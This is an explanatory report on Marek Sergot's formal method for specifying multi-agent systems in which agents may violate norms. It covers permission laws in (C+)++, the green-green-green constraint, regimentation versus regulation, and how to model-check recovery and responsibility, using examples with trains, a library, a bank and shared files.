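# Marek Sergot's "Modelling unreliable and untrustworthy agent behaviour": specifying systems whose agents may break the rules

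## The paper and the problem it addresses

"Modelling unreliable and untrustworthy agent behaviour" is a 2005 book chapter by Marek Sergot, a computer scientist at Imperial College London. It concerns multi-agent systems, in which several agents (programs, robots or people) act independently and affect one another. Because the agents act independently, the designer of the system cannot dictate each of their moves and usually sets rules for them instead. Bidders in an online auction are subject to such rules, as are trains that share a stretch of single track.

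The obvious way to check a set of rules is to assume that every agent follows them and see whether the system then behaves well. This check alone doesn't show what happens when an agent breaks a rule, and in many systems some agent eventually will.

In *(C+)++*, a technical report on the same formal method, Sergot (2004) works through an example with two trains. They run in opposite directions around a double track that narrows to a single line through a tunnel. If both are in the tunnel at once, they collide. The designer adds a rule that no train may enter the tunnel unless the other has just come out. Wiebe van der Hoek, Michael Wooldridge and colleagues had already used the example to study whether such rules, known in the field as "social laws", are effective. A computer check shows that if the trains have not collided so far and both obey the rule, they will not collide at the next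 step.

Sergot instead used the example to study trains that may disobey. The reassuring answer shows that a collision requires a breach of the rule, but not which breaches lead to one. In Sergot's version, some early entries end in a collision and others do no harm, depending on where the second train is and what it does next. After a collision, neither train can move again. A designer would want to know this before deciding whether to install a signal, add a controller or alter the trains so that they cannot enter early.

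With this approach, Sergot says, the designer can still verify, as usual, what holds when every agent complies, and can also analyse what holds when some do not and whether additional control, enforcement or recovery mechanisms help. Sergot refers the reader to the 2005 chapter for demonstrations on small examples.

### Norms and violations

A norm is a rule that specifies which states or actions are permitted. An agent may be able to break a norm, and a violation is a state or action that occurs even though a norm does not permit it.

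Even a small branch library is a multi-agent system, whose agents include the borrower, the librarian and the program that sends out reminders. Suppose the library has a norm that books must be returned within three weeks. If the borrower still has the book on the twenty-second day, a violation has occurred. The library couldn't prevent it because it has no control over the book once it has left the building.

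In this case the violation is a state (the book is overdue), but a violation could also be an action, such as tearing out a page. Sergot's method has one form of rule for states and another for actions.

Some restrictions on a borrower are not norms in this sense, because the borrower cannot break them. If the self-service machine refuses to issue a seventh book, a borrower with six cannot take another from it. Building a restriction into the system like this is called regimentation. The alternative, regulation, leaves the violation possible and deals with it by other means.

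The library example also shows why a specification has to include the behaviour it forbids. Most libraries have rules that apply only once a book is overdue, such as fining the borrower or barring them from borrowing anything else until they return it. If the designer described only well-behaved loans, the rule about fines would have nothing to apply to, and nobody could use the description to check whether fines ever lead to books being returned. For the same reason, it matters to distinguish what agents cannot do from what they may not do. If a model treats forbidden actions as impossible, the system will appear safe, but that result is worthless wherever agents can perform those actions.

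### Unreliable agents and untrustworthy agents

In their ordinary senses, the two adjectives in Sergot's title describe different failures. An unreliable agent fails because of a fault or circumstances beyond its control. For example, a library borrower may be in hospital when a book is due, or the reminder program may have crashed. An untrustworthy agent may break a rule deliberately, perhaps because it gains by doing so, as when a borrower likes the book and means to keep it.

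Deliberate violations are a particular worry in open systems, where outsiders can bring in agents that the designer has never inspected, and in competitive ones, where agents have different goals. Sergot has such settings in mind, since the procedures he wants to represent include auctions, negotiations and the formation of contracts. One of his sample rules forbids an agent to communicate an offer that it has no power to make, because the institution regards such offers as anti-social. The other participants would receive the same invalid offer whether a bidding program sent it because its record of the auction was out of date or because its owner hoped to clog the auction with worthless messages.

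This is why one model can cover both failures. In Sergot's method, the designer first describes everything the agents can do, then marks each state, and each step from one state to the next, as permitted or not permitted. The mark depends on what happens and in what circumstances, but not on the agent's motive. If one borrower is in hospital and another means to keep the book, both books reach the same forbidden state on the same day, and the same things can happen next: a late return, a fine, a replacement, or nothing. If the designer asks whether a book can stay out indefinitely without anyone at the library noticing, the answer holds for both borrowers. In the technical report, Sergot writes about agents that "fail to comply with norms", a phrase that fits either borrower.

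A model of this type also specifies what can happen but not how likely it is. This is sensible caution for untrustworthy agents, since someone looking for a weak point may well find the one sequence of moves that would almost never happen by accident. It is more of a limitation for unreliable agents. A library that loses one book in ten thousand because borrowers are in hospital may reasonably decide to do nothing about it, but it needs frequencies to make that decision, and the model does not contain them.

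Motive matters again when the designer chooses a remedy. The basic trains example assumes that a train about to enter the tunnel can observe where the other one is. In a variant that Sergot attributes to the 2005 chapter, a semaphore lets the trains communicate their positions to each other. This helps a driver who would obey the rule if he knew where the other train was, but not one who knows and enters anyway. The second driver calls for a different mechanism, and Sergot mentions two further kinds in connection with the chapter, namely additional agents that act as controllers and restrictions on what the agents can do. Similarly, in the library example, a reminder helps a forgetful borrower, but a fine is more likely to influence a calculating one.

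Failure and violation do not always coincide, because an agent can fail badly without breaking any rule. If one of the trains breaks down inside the tunnel, it commits no violation, since the rules in the technical report always permit a train to stand still. The other train obeys its own rule and waits outside forever. The trains have not collided and neither has broken a rule, but the train service has stopped. A designer who searches only for violations will miss this failure.

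One way to catch the breakdown is to add a norm that obliges a train in the tunnel to move on. The language treats an obligation to perform an action as shorthand for a prohibition on omitting it. The breakdown then counts as a violation, although nobody is to blame for it. In this framework, "violation" means only that something happened which the designer had classed as not permitted.

### Where the chapter comes from

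The chapter originated in MSRAS 2004, an international workshop on monitoring, security and rescue techniques in multi-agent systems, held in Płock, Poland, on 7–9 June 2004. The workshop covered uses of knowledge-based technology in security, including monitoring, control, and crisis and rescue management. People in these fields routinely plan for failure. *Monitoring, Security, and Rescue Techniques in Multiagent Systems* (Dunin-Kęplicz, Jankowski and colleagues, 2005) collects "extended and improved versions" of selected contributions. Springer published the volume on 14 January 2005. It contains 48 papers in nearly 600 pages, with Sergot's on pages 161–178.

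The technical report covers some of the same material as the chapter. Sergot issued it in June 2004, the month of the workshop, as report 2004/8 of Imperial's Department of Computing. He revised it in April 2005, three months after the Springer volume appeared, and the revised text refers to the chapter several times. The 88-page report defines the formal language, shows how to translate it into a form that existing software can process, and gives the simple version of the trains example. It refers readers to the chapter for the more elaborate versions, which add mechanisms to make the trains comply. Sergot had produced a preliminary version of the language during AlfeBiite, an EU-funded project.

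By then Sergot had been working on law and logic for more than twenty years. In 1986 Sergot, Robert Kowalski and four colleagues published a version of the British Nationality Act as a logic program, a set of if-then rules from which a computer can work out who is a British citizen. In the same year Kowalski and Sergot introduced the event calculus, a logical method for working out from a record of events which facts hold at a given time. Neither project depended on the idea of a violation. Rules of nationality mostly define who counts as a citizen, and a person who doesn't meet a definition hasn't disobeyed it. Much of the rest of the law sets out what people must do and then, often at greater length, what follows if they don't, such as damages for a broken contract or a penalty for an unpaid tax. From the early 1990s Sergot wrote with Andrew Jones on using deontic logic, the logic of obligation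 and permission, to represent law. In 1996 Henry Prakken and Sergot published a study of contrary-to-duty obligations, which are duties that arise when somebody has failed in another duty, such as the duty to pay the library's fine. A researcher with this background will expect the specification of a computer system, like a statute, to deal with those who break it.

Sergot returns to citizenship in the technical report, this time adding a prohibition. He imagines a republic in which the birth of a child counts as the acquisition of citizenship if either parent is a citizen. The republic then forbids couples who already have a child from having another. The prohibition does not make a second birth impossible. Nor does it generally ban the second child from acquiring citizenship, since there may be other routes that are not forbidden, such as naturalisation. If parents who are citizens have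 a second child anyway, the citizenship rule still applies, so the child is a citizen even though the birth was forbidden.

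## How to specify what agents can do and what they may do

A specification has to record separately that the forbidden birth in Sergot's republic is possible, that it breaks a norm, and that it makes the child a citizen. Sergot does this in (C+)++, which extends an existing language, C+, with laws about permission and about what an action counts as. In *A Unified Logical Framework for Reasoning about Deontic Properties* (2023), Kulicki, Trypuz and colleagues, including Sergot, list the 2005 chapter among the works that present C+ with permission laws, later called nC+.

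One of Sergot's examples, a bank with a single customer, illustrates most of the method. The customer can withdraw 10 or 20 euro or deposit 10. The balance is always a multiple of 10 and can be negative.

### Describing what can happen

A labelled transition system is a triple `(S, A, R)`, where `S` is a set of states, `A` is a set of labels for events, and `R` is a set of transitions. A transition `(s, ε, s′)` means that event `ε` takes the system from state `s` to state `s′`. In the bank example, a state is a balance, so `(10, withdraw 20, −10)` is a transition.

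An event can occur in a state if `R` contains at least one transition that starts in that state and is labelled with that event. When the outcome is uncertain, there may be several such transitions with different end states. A label can also cover simultaneous actions by different agents. In one of Sergot's examples, three trains can each move or stay idle, and whistle or not, and a single label records what all three do.

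Listing every transition by hand would be hopeless for any system of realistic size. C+, which Enrico Giunchiglia, Joohyung Lee and three colleagues set out in full in 2004, lets the designer write general laws instead. A program then works out the states and transitions. The basic law has the form `α causes F if G`. It means that if `G` holds now and an event of type `α` occurs, `F` holds in the next state. For the bank, one such law would be:

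`deposit10 causes balance = 10 if balance = 0`

In C+, a law can say that an action "causes" a result even when the action doesn't actually bring it about. Sergot gives the example of Jack, who is always tired when he leaves work. The designer can write that leaving work "causes" Jack to be tired, although nobody thinks that leaving is what tires him.

Most things stay the same when something else changes. If the bank has a second customer, Bob, his balance should not change when the first customer makes a deposit. This is not automatic in C+, so the designer has to declare Bob's balance `inertial`. The declaration is shorthand for a set of laws, one for each possible value. If Bob had 50 euro before the event and still has 50 after it, the law for 50 accounts for that value.

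This works, though it sounds circular, because of how C+ determines which transitions exist. A step is a transition only if the laws account for every value in its end state and for no conflicting value. After the first customer's deposit, the inertia law accounts for Bob's 50 euro, and no law would account for 60. When Bob himself deposits 10 euro, a "causes" law produces the 60, and the inertia law for 50 no longer applies. If the designer forgets the declaration, no law accounts for Bob's balance after the first customer's deposit, so the model contains no such deposit.

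To rule out an event deliberately, the designer writes `nonexecutable α if G`. This removes every transition of type `α` from the states in which `G` holds. It is another "causes" law, whose result is a contradiction. No state can satisfy a contradiction, so the event cannot lead to any state. Sergot uses such a law to prevent anyone from loading a gun and firing it at the same moment. The bank might use one for a cash machine that has run out of notes. Both laws describe what is possible, regardless of what the designer would prefer.

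### Marking what is permitted

The second layer specifies the permitted states, `S_green`, a subset of `S`, and the permitted transitions, `R_green`, a subset of `R`. All other states and transitions are red. Because `R_green` is a subset of `R`, an agent can have permission only for possible transitions. The colours do not change what agents can do.

There are two forms of permission law. `not-permitted F` makes every state in which `F` holds red. `not-permitted α if ψ` makes a transition of type `α` red when it occurs in circumstances `ψ`. The bank has one law of each form:

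`not-permitted balance < 0`

`not-permitted withdraw if balance ≤ 0`

A state that no law mentions is green, and so is a transition, subject to one constraint described below. Sergot considered the opposite default, on which everything is forbidden unless a law permits it, and found it "more awkward and rather unnatural". His choice keeps specifications short, but a harmful action that the designer overlooks counts as permitted. By contrast, a firewall that blocks all traffic except what its rules allow will block harmless traffic that its designer overlooked.

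### The green-green-green constraint

Neither of the bank's laws deals directly with a customer who has 10 euro and withdraws 20. The law about withdrawals applies only when the balance is zero or negative, and the law about overdrafts applies to states. By default the withdrawal would be green, although it takes the account into a forbidden state.

Sergot excludes this with the green-green-green constraint, which requires a permitted transition from a permitted state to lead to a permitted state. In symbols, if `(s, ε, s′)` is in `R_green` and `s` is in `S_green`, then `s′` is in `S_green`. The withdrawal starts in a green state and ends in a red one, so it must be a red transition.

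The start, the transition and the end can each be green or red, which gives eight combinations. The constraint excludes only one. The bank can produce the other seven, though two of them need an extra rule.

| Start | Transition | End | Example from the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| green | green | green | withdraw 10 from a balance of 20 |
| green | green | red | excluded |
| green | red | green | withdraw 10 from a balance of 20, if the bank bans withdrawals below 20 |
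| green | red | red | withdraw 20 from a balance of 10 |
| red | green | green | deposit 10 at a balance of −10 |
| red | green | red | deposit 10 at a balance of −20 |
| red | red | green | deposit 10 in stolen notes at a balance of −10, if the bank bans such deposits |
| red | red | red | withdraw 10 at a balance of −10 |

Sergot colours all the states first. A transition is then red if an action law forbids it or if it leads from a green state to a red one, and the remaining transitions are green. If a program instead made every unmentioned transition green before applying the constraint, withdrawing 20 euro from a balance of 10 would be green, even though it leads to −10, which is red. The constraint could then hold only if the balance of 10 were also red. That would make 0 red, because a deposit at 0 leads to 10, and 20 red, because a withdrawal of 10 from 20 also leads to 10, and so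 on upwards until every balance was red.

The constraint saves the designer from having to list every action that leads to a forbidden situation. Suppose that the republic, for some reason, does not permit the children of Adam and Eve to be citizens. A single state law expresses this:

`not-permitted citizen(X) ∧ parent(X, Adam) ∧ parent(X, Eve)`

If Adam or Eve is a citizen, their child becomes a citizen at birth, and the birth leads to a red state. The birth is therefore red if it starts from a green state. A later naturalisation, or any other step from a green state that would make the child a citizen, is also red. If neither parent is a citizen, the birth itself remains green.

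Sergot infers that the birth is not permitted "whenever" one of the parents is a citizen, which is slightly too strong. Once Adam and Eve have a child who is a citizen, such as Cain, every state in which Cain remains a citizen is red. Abel's birth then starts from a red state, where the constraint does not apply, so it is green under this law alone. Forbidding each birth separately also requires an action law.

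Kulicki and colleagues offer an optional supplement for such cases, under which a step between two red states is itself red if a permitted step to a green state is available. Another of Sergot's examples shows the effect most clearly. Two men and a woman live in two rooms, one person changes rooms at each step, and a man and a woman may not be alone together. If the woman is alone with one of the men, she can walk into the other room and be alone with the other. Her move starts and ends in a red state, so the original constraint leaves it green. The supplement makes it red, because either man could have moved instead and restored a permitted state. It is debatable whether she should be at fault because somebody else could have moved, and Kulicki and colleagues themselves say that the supplement may not suit systems with several agents.

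They are much more confident about the original constraint, which they call "a fundamental well-formedness principle", although they make it optional. But it has an awkward consequence when results depend partly on luck. In their example, a builder has a contract to finish some work by a deadline. The builder works safely and may or may not finish in time, so the model contains a transition for each outcome, with the same start and label. The constraint makes the transition red if the work is unfinished and leaves it green if the work is done, even though the builder behaved identically in both cases.

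This is acceptable if the colours are the designer's judgement of how the whole system behaved. It is not much use as an instruction to the builder, because the builder cannot choose between the two transitions. Kulicki and colleagues mention "absence of moral luck" as another requirement a designer might place on a set of norms.

### Why the result of an action does not settle its colour

In an older and simpler theory, dynamic deontic logic, the designer colours only the states, and the status of every action follows from that. John-Jules Meyer, a Dutch computer scientist, built it by adding a symbol for "trouble" to a logic of actions in *A different approach to deontic logic* (1988). An action is forbidden exactly when it leads to a state of trouble.

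Agents must be able to act sensibly when something is already wrong, but Meyer's rule can forbid them to. A customer who is 20 euro overdrawn and deposits 10 is still overdrawn, so the deposit is forbidden. Kulicki and colleagues make the same objection with an overdue debt. Under the rule, the debtor may not pay taxes, give flowers to a neighbour or even repay part of the debt, because a debt is still overdue after each of these actions.

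When there are several agents, the consequences also affect those who have done nothing wrong. Sergot notes that if one of the bank's customers is overdrawn, the other is not permitted to deposit or withdraw money, because the first customer will still be overdrawn afterwards. The green-green-green constraint avoids these consequences because it applies only when the starting state is green.

Meyer's rule also has trouble with wrongdoing that doesn't show in the final state. The builder in the contract example might work unsafely but have no accident and finish on time. Nothing is wrong with the final state, even though the safety rules forbade the way the builder reached it. A coloured transition system represents this as a red transition to a green state.

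A defender of Meyer's rule could reply that the state should include a record of the unsafe work, and that this record is the trouble. This reply works in this case, but if the record persists, the system remains in trouble and the rule forbids everything the builder does next, which was the original difficulty.

Other logicians had addressed the problem with similar classifications before Sergot. Van der Meyden's *The Dynamic Logic of Permission*, first presented in 1990 and published in a journal in 1996, classified transitions directly and left states uncoloured. A 1996 article on databases by José Carmo and Andrew Jones divided both states and transitions into ideal and sub-ideal ones, with a constraint similar to Sergot's green-green-green. These earlier logicians were mainly looking for axioms, whereas Sergot provided a language in which a designer can specify a system and its norms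 so that a program can work out the colours. *Deontic Dynamic Logic*, Meyer's 2019 retrospective on the field, includes red and green states and transitions among the more expressive ways of handling violations.

Van der Meyden also distinguished two meanings of permission. Someone who hears "you may have tea or coffee" will normally conclude that either is fine, which logicians call free choice permission. A weaker kind of permission is only the lack of a prohibition. In the system of Kulicki and colleagues, a type of action is permitted in a state if at least one transition of that type is green. A customer with a balance of 10 euro is thus permitted to "withdraw", because withdrawing 10 is green, even though withdrawing 20 is red. Showing this customer the message "you may withdraw" would be misleading. To justify the message, the designer would have to check that every available withdrawal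 was green.

### Power is not permission

In auctions, contracts and other institutions, an action may be possible but fail to have its intended effect. For example, Jeremy, who is ten, offers to sell his father's car to Alex. He has made an offer in the sense that he said the words and Alex heard them, but not in the legal sense. The offer is void because a ten-year-old has no legal power to sell the car.

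Sergot represents the attempt to make an offer and the valid offer as two actions, `Jeremy signals offer` and `Jeremy : offer`, connected by a "counts as" law. The law `α counts as β if G` means that, in circumstances `G`, any event of type `α` is also an event of type `β` and has the effects of both. An agent has the power to perform an institutional action if its attempt counts as that action. An adult owner has this power over a car, but Jeremy does not.

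Permission is a separate matter. Jeremy's father may tell him not to offer the car to anyone, and the prohibition makes sense even though Jeremy's offers are void. What the father forbids is the attempt:

`not-permitted Jeremy signals offer`

Without that law, Jeremy's attempt would be permitted but would still achieve nothing. By contrast, the birth of the republic's second child was forbidden but had its full legal effect.

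Ordinary language blurs the distinction between what agents can do and what they may do. Sergot's model of an auction includes the rule that no agent may bid twice in succession. If the designer writes this rule as `nonexecutable`, the bidder cannot send the second bid. If the designer writes it as a `not-permitted` law, the bidder can send the bid and raise the price, but breaks a norm by doing so. If the designer withholds the power to bid, the message arrives but does not change the price. Sergot intends the third version, and he warns that "may" and "can" in the auction rules define a valid bid and have nothing to do with permission.

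### Mistakes in writing the specification

The most damaging mistake is to write a prohibition as an impossibility, as discussed in the library example. In C+, the single word `nonexecutable` is enough to make this mistake. If the bank's designer applies it to the withdrawal of 20 euro from a balance of 10, but the cash machine would pay out, the model lacks a transition that can happen in the bank.

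Such a model would be accurate for a kind of system that Frank Dignum of Utrecht University describes in an abstract in Goble and Meyer's *Deontic Logic and Artificial Normative Systems* (2006). Some electronic marketplaces have software "governors" that intercept every deviating action before it takes effect. If the designer has chosen the allowed interactions well, agents there cannot violate the norms.

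A designer can make the same mistake while trying to express the green-green-green constraint. The laws of C+ cannot make the colour of a transition depend on the state that follows it, so Sergot had to go beyond the language. He rejects two ways of approximating the constraint in C+. In the bank example, either one would delete the withdrawal from 10 to −10 instead of making it red.

Other impossibilities arise even though nobody meant to prohibit anything. In one of Sergot's examples, winning the lottery makes a person rich, and the dead are not rich. Each law seems reasonable, but together they imply that nobody can die at the moment of winning. Sergot fixes the description by specifying that winning makes a person rich only if they do not die at the same time.

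A "counts as" law that omits necessary conditions can have a similar effect. Suppose that raising a hand counts as starting a race, and that a race cannot start until the runners are ready. The model then implies that the starter is physically unable to raise a hand before the runners are ready, because doing so would start the race. Some researchers have concluded that the connection between an action and what it counts as should allow exceptions. Sergot thinks the law itself is wrong, because raising a hand counts as starting the race only when the runners are ready. He adds that such absurd results are useful in a system specification, because they reveal a flaw that the designer can correct.

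Dignum identifies a mistake that is harder to notice, because it produces no absurd result. Norms often use more abstract terms than the model does. A norm might forbid agents to "reveal" some information, while the model contains only actions such as sending a message. If none of these actions counts as revealing anything, every agent complies, whatever it sends and to whom. The designer has to connect the two, for example with a law under which sending a customer's balance to a third party counts as revealing it.

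## How to test a system whose agents break the rules

Once a specification separates what agents can do from what they may do, the designer can ask what happens if every agent complies, what can happen after a violation, and whether the system then returns to a permitted state. The following example, invented for this report, is small enough to check by hand.

Two programs, `a` and `b`, share a file. Both can hold it open for editing at the same time, but the designer forbids this because one could overwrite the other's changes. The model has four states, 00, 10, 01 and 11. The first digit is for `a` and the second for `b`, and 1 means that the program holds the file, so in state 10 only `a` holds it. At every step each program can keep or change its status, so each state has four transitions out of it and the model has 16 in all.

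A state law makes state 11 red. The three transitions into 11 from the other states are also red, because of the green-green-green constraint. The other 13 transitions are green, including all four that start in 11.

### Putting the questions to the model

If the system starts in 00 and makes only green transitions, it never reaches 11. The green-green-green constraint guarantees this for any system that starts in a green state. The designer still has to check that compliance is possible, since a green state might have no green transition out of it. In this example, each green state has three such transitions.

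From 11, the system can move to any other state in one step or stay where it is. It can therefore always recover, but it might not, because both programs could hold the file forever. A designer who looked only for red transitions would miss this possibility, since staying in 11 is a green transition. Robert Craven, in *Policies, Norms and Actions*, warns of the same mistake and recommends looking for any transition, red or green, that ends in a red state.

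For larger systems, the designer needs software. The Causal Calculator, a program from the University of Texas, translates the laws of C+ into formulas of propositional logic. It then calls a solver, which searches for a way to make all the formulas true together. For a two-step run of the file example, the formulas would include statements such as "`a` holds the file at time 0" and "`b` changes its status at step 1". To check whether the system can get from 00 to 11 in two steps, the designer adds the start and end states as further formulas. Any solution describes a run, such as one in which both programs open the file at the first step and keep it at the second. If there is no solution, no such run exists.

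This kind of search covers only runs of a chosen length. To check whether the system must eventually recover, however long the run, the designer can use a model checker, which takes account of every state the system can reach. Craven and Sergot rewrote the Causal Calculator as a program called iCCalc, which can pass a transition system to the model checker NuSMV. The designer can then check whether the system reaches a green state on some path from state 11, or on every path. In the file example, it does on at least one path, but not on the path that stays in 11 forever.

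### Comparing two repairs

One repair is to have the operating system block the three transitions into state 11. Another lets the programs open the file but adds a controller that always takes it from `b` when the system is in 11. Program `a` can still keep or release the file at that step, so the system moves from 11 to 10 or 00.

| | No repair | Blocking | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitions in the model | 16 | 13 | 14 |
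| Transitions reachable from 00 | 16 | 9 | 14 |
| Can the system get from 00 to 11? | yes | no | yes |
| Longest possible stay in 11 | unlimited | unlimited, if the system starts there | one step |

Blocking works as long as the system starts in a green state. If it starts in 11, perhaps because somebody restored a backup in which both programs had the file open, nothing forces either program to release the file.

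Craven found the same gap in a variant of Sergot's rooms example, with one man and one woman in four rooms arranged in a square. Again they may not be alone together, and a software component grants or refuses each request to move. If it granted every request, 28 transitions would end in red states. Craven's first set of policies reduced this only to 26. The second left five, all of which kept the system in the red state it was already in. The third set added an obligation to separate, under which the man must move clockwise if the policies allow it, and otherwise the woman must move anticlockwise. No transition into a red state remained, so the pair could be alone together only at the start.

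The controller in the file example has the opposite strengths. It ends every violation after one step, wherever the system started, but it doesn't stop `b` from opening the file again immediately, so the system can alternate between states 10 and 11 forever.

The controller also gives `a` a way to take the file from `b`. If `b` holds the file, `a` can open it too and wait for the controller to remove `b`. The model includes this route, from 01 to 11 to 10, but doesn't show how likely `a` is to use it. The model also assumes that the controller never fails. To test a controller that sometimes fails, the designer would have to put back the two transitions that the controller removed, so the model would again have its original 16 transitions.

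### Rules for the system and rules for its agents

The ban on state 11 is a system norm, which describes how the designer thinks the whole system should behave. It is little use as an instruction to either program, because whether the system enters state 11 depends on what both programs do. To instruct a program, the designer needs agent-specific norms, each of which guides one agent's conduct. Suppose each program has the rule "do not take the file while the other holds it".

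| Step | Rule for `a` | Rule for `b` | System norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 to 10: `a` takes the file | kept | kept | kept |
| 00 to 11: both take it at once | kept | kept | broken |
| 10 to 01: `a` releases it as `b` takes it | kept | broken | kept |
| 10 to 11: `b` takes it while `a` keeps it | kept | broken | broken |

When both programs take the file at once, neither breaks its rule, because nobody held the file when they acted, but the system ends up in the forbidden state. In the simultaneous handover, `b` breaks its rule by taking the file while `a` still holds it, but the system goes from one permitted state to another. So agents can break the system norm while following their own rules, and an agent can break its own rule without breaking the system norm.

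Sergot argues in *Action and Agency in Norm-Governed Multi-agent Systems* (2008), the opening paper of *Engineering Societies in the Agents World VIII* (Artikis, O'Hare and colleagues, 2008), that a rule such as "do not bring about state 11" cannot guide an individual agent. An agent-specific norm has to refer to things that the agent can perceive and actions that it can perform. As a minimum, Sergot requires the "absence of moral luck": if an agent does the same thing in the same state, its action must have the same colour whatever the others do. The rule about state 11 fails this test because if `a` opens the file in state 00, it breaks the rule if `b` happens to open it too, and otherwise complies.

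A better repair would be to have the programs take turns, with `a` allowed to open the file only at odd steps and `b` only at even ones. Combined with the original rule, this keeps the system out of state 11. The state then has to include whose turn it is, which doubles the number of states to eight.

The designer must also decide whether to colour the handover red for the whole system. Sergot's optional constraint, "local-global coherence", would do so, because it makes a transition red for the whole system whenever any agent breaks its own rule. Neither program's changes are at risk during the handover, so this seems too strict if the colours are meant to show when the file is in danger, but reasonable if they are meant to show whether everything is working as designed.

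To colour each agent's conduct separately, the model has to distinguish what each one did. Craven and Sergot introduced "strands" for this purpose in *Agent strands in the action language nC+* (2008). An agent's strand is its part of a transition label. In the handover, `a`'s strand is the release and `b`'s is the taking. The designer can then hold some agents' strands fixed and ask what would have happened if another agent had acted differently.

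### When an agent cannot comply

In the file example, a program can always comply by leaving the file alone. Agents often have less freedom, as Sergot shows with the original rooms example. Two men and a woman share two rooms, and only one person can pass through the doorway at each step. Four of the eight possible arrangements are red because they leave the woman alone with one of the men.

Sergot adds agent-specific norms to help the system recover. Whenever a man and a woman are alone together, every man must move to the room on the left and the woman must move to the room on the right. Anyone already in the required room must stay there. At other times the agents may move as they please.

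The agents cannot always obey these rules, because only one person can get through the doorway at a time. Suppose the woman is on the left with one man and the other man is on the right. The woman must go right and the man on the right must go left, but they cannot both get through. iCCalc found two states in which the three agents could not all comply: this one, and the same arrangement with the men swapped. If several people could use the doorway at once, obeying the rules would always restore a permitted state.

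Sergot classifies a breach by asking whether the agent could have complied while everyone else acted as they did. If it could have, its behaviour is "sub-standard"; otherwise the breach is unavoidable. When the man on the right goes through the doorway first, the woman's failure to move is unavoidable. When nobody moves, the behaviour of both is sub-standard, because either could have used the empty doorway.

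A more extreme case is an agent that would break its rules whatever anyone did, for example because one rule requires it to leave the room and another requires it to stay. In his 2008 paper, Sergot treats this as a sign of badly designed rules. He does not treat the conflict at the doorway as a flaw, because the agents there act independently, without communicating, and he considers it impractical to write rules that anticipate every combination of moves.

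The designer can use these categories to test what happens if agents comply whenever the others leave them able to, which is a more realistic assumption than perfect compliance. iCCalc does this by discarding every transition in which some agent's behaviour is sub-standard. In the rooms example, the system then returns to a green state within two steps. If the woman gets through the doorway first, she is alone with the other man, but he must go left at the next step, which ends the violation. The agents may later cause another violation, since their rules do not restrict them in green states.

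Sergot also reports that if the two men always comply when they can, the woman does too. He takes this as evidence that some agents can force others to comply without sanctions, although he attributes the result to the simplicity of the example. But his diagram contains an exception. If the woman is on the right with one man, she should stay and he should leave. If she goes left, she blocks the doorway, so his breach is unavoidable while hers is sub-standard.

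### Who is responsible for a violation

The designer can also use agent strands to determine who caused a violation. On Sergot's definition, an agent brings about a red transition if, given what it did, the transition would have been red whatever the other agents did, and if some other transition from the same state would have been green. That agent is solely responsible if the transition could have been green had it acted differently while the others acted as they did. The definition does not depend on intentions, so an agent can bring about a violation without knowing it.

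Sergot applies these definitions to a second version of the rooms example, in which the recovery rules apply only to the man and woman who are alone together. Suppose again that they are on the left and the other man is on the right. If the woman obeys her rule and goes right, she is alone with the other man, so the system remains in a red state. If the man on the left disobeys his rule and goes right, he leaves her alone and is solely responsible for returning the system to a green state. A designer who wanted fast recovery would have to change these rules, since stricter enforcement would prevent the man from making that move.

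Agents can also share responsibility. If the man on the right goes left, he breaks no rule, but he prevents the woman from obeying hers, which requires her to leave. Sergot's model includes local-global coherence, so her breach makes the transition red. Both of them bring this about, because she cannot comply if he uses the doorway and does not comply if she stays where she is.

When both programs in the file example take the file at once, neither brings about the violation individually, because each one's action would have been harmless if the other had left the file alone. The test gives a clear answer only when the designer applies it to the pair, whose combined actions made the violation certain. Sergot develops the logic of such "unwitting" collective action in a separate report.

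The definition does not make `b` solely responsible when `b` takes the file while `a` keeps it, although most people would blame `b`. `a` might have released the file at the same moment, which would have made the step a green handover, so `b` did not make a red transition certain. If the designer adopts the optional local-global coherence constraint, the handover is red too, and `b` becomes solely responsible. A designer who uses the model to assign blame should therefore check how much the answer depends on this constraint.

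### Testing a communication protocol

A violation can also leave one agent unable to draw the usual conclusions from another's messages. In *A formalisation of violation, error recovery, and enforcement in the bit transmission problem*, Alessio Lomuscio and Sergot (2004) studied a sender that must transmit a single bit over a channel that may lose messages but cannot alter them. The sender keeps sending the bit until it gets an acknowledgement. The receiver does nothing until the bit arrives, then sends acknowledgements repeatedly.

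If the sender and receiver both follow the protocol, a sender that gets an acknowledgement knows that the receiver knows the bit. Here, an agent knows something if it is true in every reachable system state consistent with the agent's local state.

In an earlier report on the problem, *The bit transmission problem revisited* (2002), Lomuscio and Sergot test whether communication remains reliable in three variations. In one, the receiver may fail to send an acknowledgement when it should. In another, it may send one when it should not, and they also analyse procedures for recovering from this error. The last variation combines both faults and adds a controller to enforce the protocol.

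Franco Raimondi and Lomuscio (2005), in *Automatic verification of multi-agent systems by model checking*, ran the two single-fault cases through a model checker called MCMAS. Missing acknowledgements did not damage the sender's knowledge, since any acknowledgement that arrived was genuine. False acknowledgements destroyed that knowledge, and the sender could even stop transmitting before the bit had got through. A weaker property held in both cases: assuming that the receiver is working correctly, the sender knows that the receiver knows the bit. This property usefully states what the sender is taking on trust, but it offers no protection if the receiver is faulty.

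The two results also show how much the conclusions depend on which failures the designer chooses to model. A designer who considered only missing acknowledgements would have concluded that every acknowledgement could be trusted. Neither model includes a channel that turns a 0 into a 1, so neither check can show whether the protocol would still work with such a channel.

Adding failures and agents makes the model larger. The bit transmission check took about a twentieth of a second. Raimondi and Lomuscio also tested a protocol that lets diners discover whether one of them has paid the bill without revealing who. That check took 1.2 seconds with three diners, almost 11 minutes with seven, and 2 hours and 40 minutes with eight. Some of the last increase occurred because the software failed to find a compact way to store the model.

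MCMAS represents whole sets of states as logical formulas instead of listing each state. Raimondi and Lomuscio note that programs using this technique have verified systems with around 10⁴⁰ states. Even so, each additional program in the file example doubles the number of states and quadruples the number of transitions. Ten programs give 1,024 states and more than a million transitions, and 20 give about a million states and a trillion transitions.

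Sergot acknowledges the problem and suggests building a smaller model from one agent's point of view by merging states that the agent cannot tell apart. This loses some information. If `a` could not see whether `b` had the file open, the smaller model would merge state 10, which is permitted, with state 11, which is not.

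## Whether to prevent violations or respond to them

A designer who knows what a violation can lead to still has to decide whether to prevent it or respond to it. In the file example, the operating system made the violation impossible, which is regimentation. The controller let the violation happen and then ended it, which is a form of regulation.

### Where the distinction comes from

The distinction developed from work by Andrew Jones and Sergot in the early 1990s, which used Imperial College's library regulations as an example. In *Deontic logic in the representation of law* (1992), they argued that a formal description needs deontic logic whenever it has to distinguish what ought to be the case from what is. A 1995 version of the paper, *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems*, extends the argument to the specification of computer systems.

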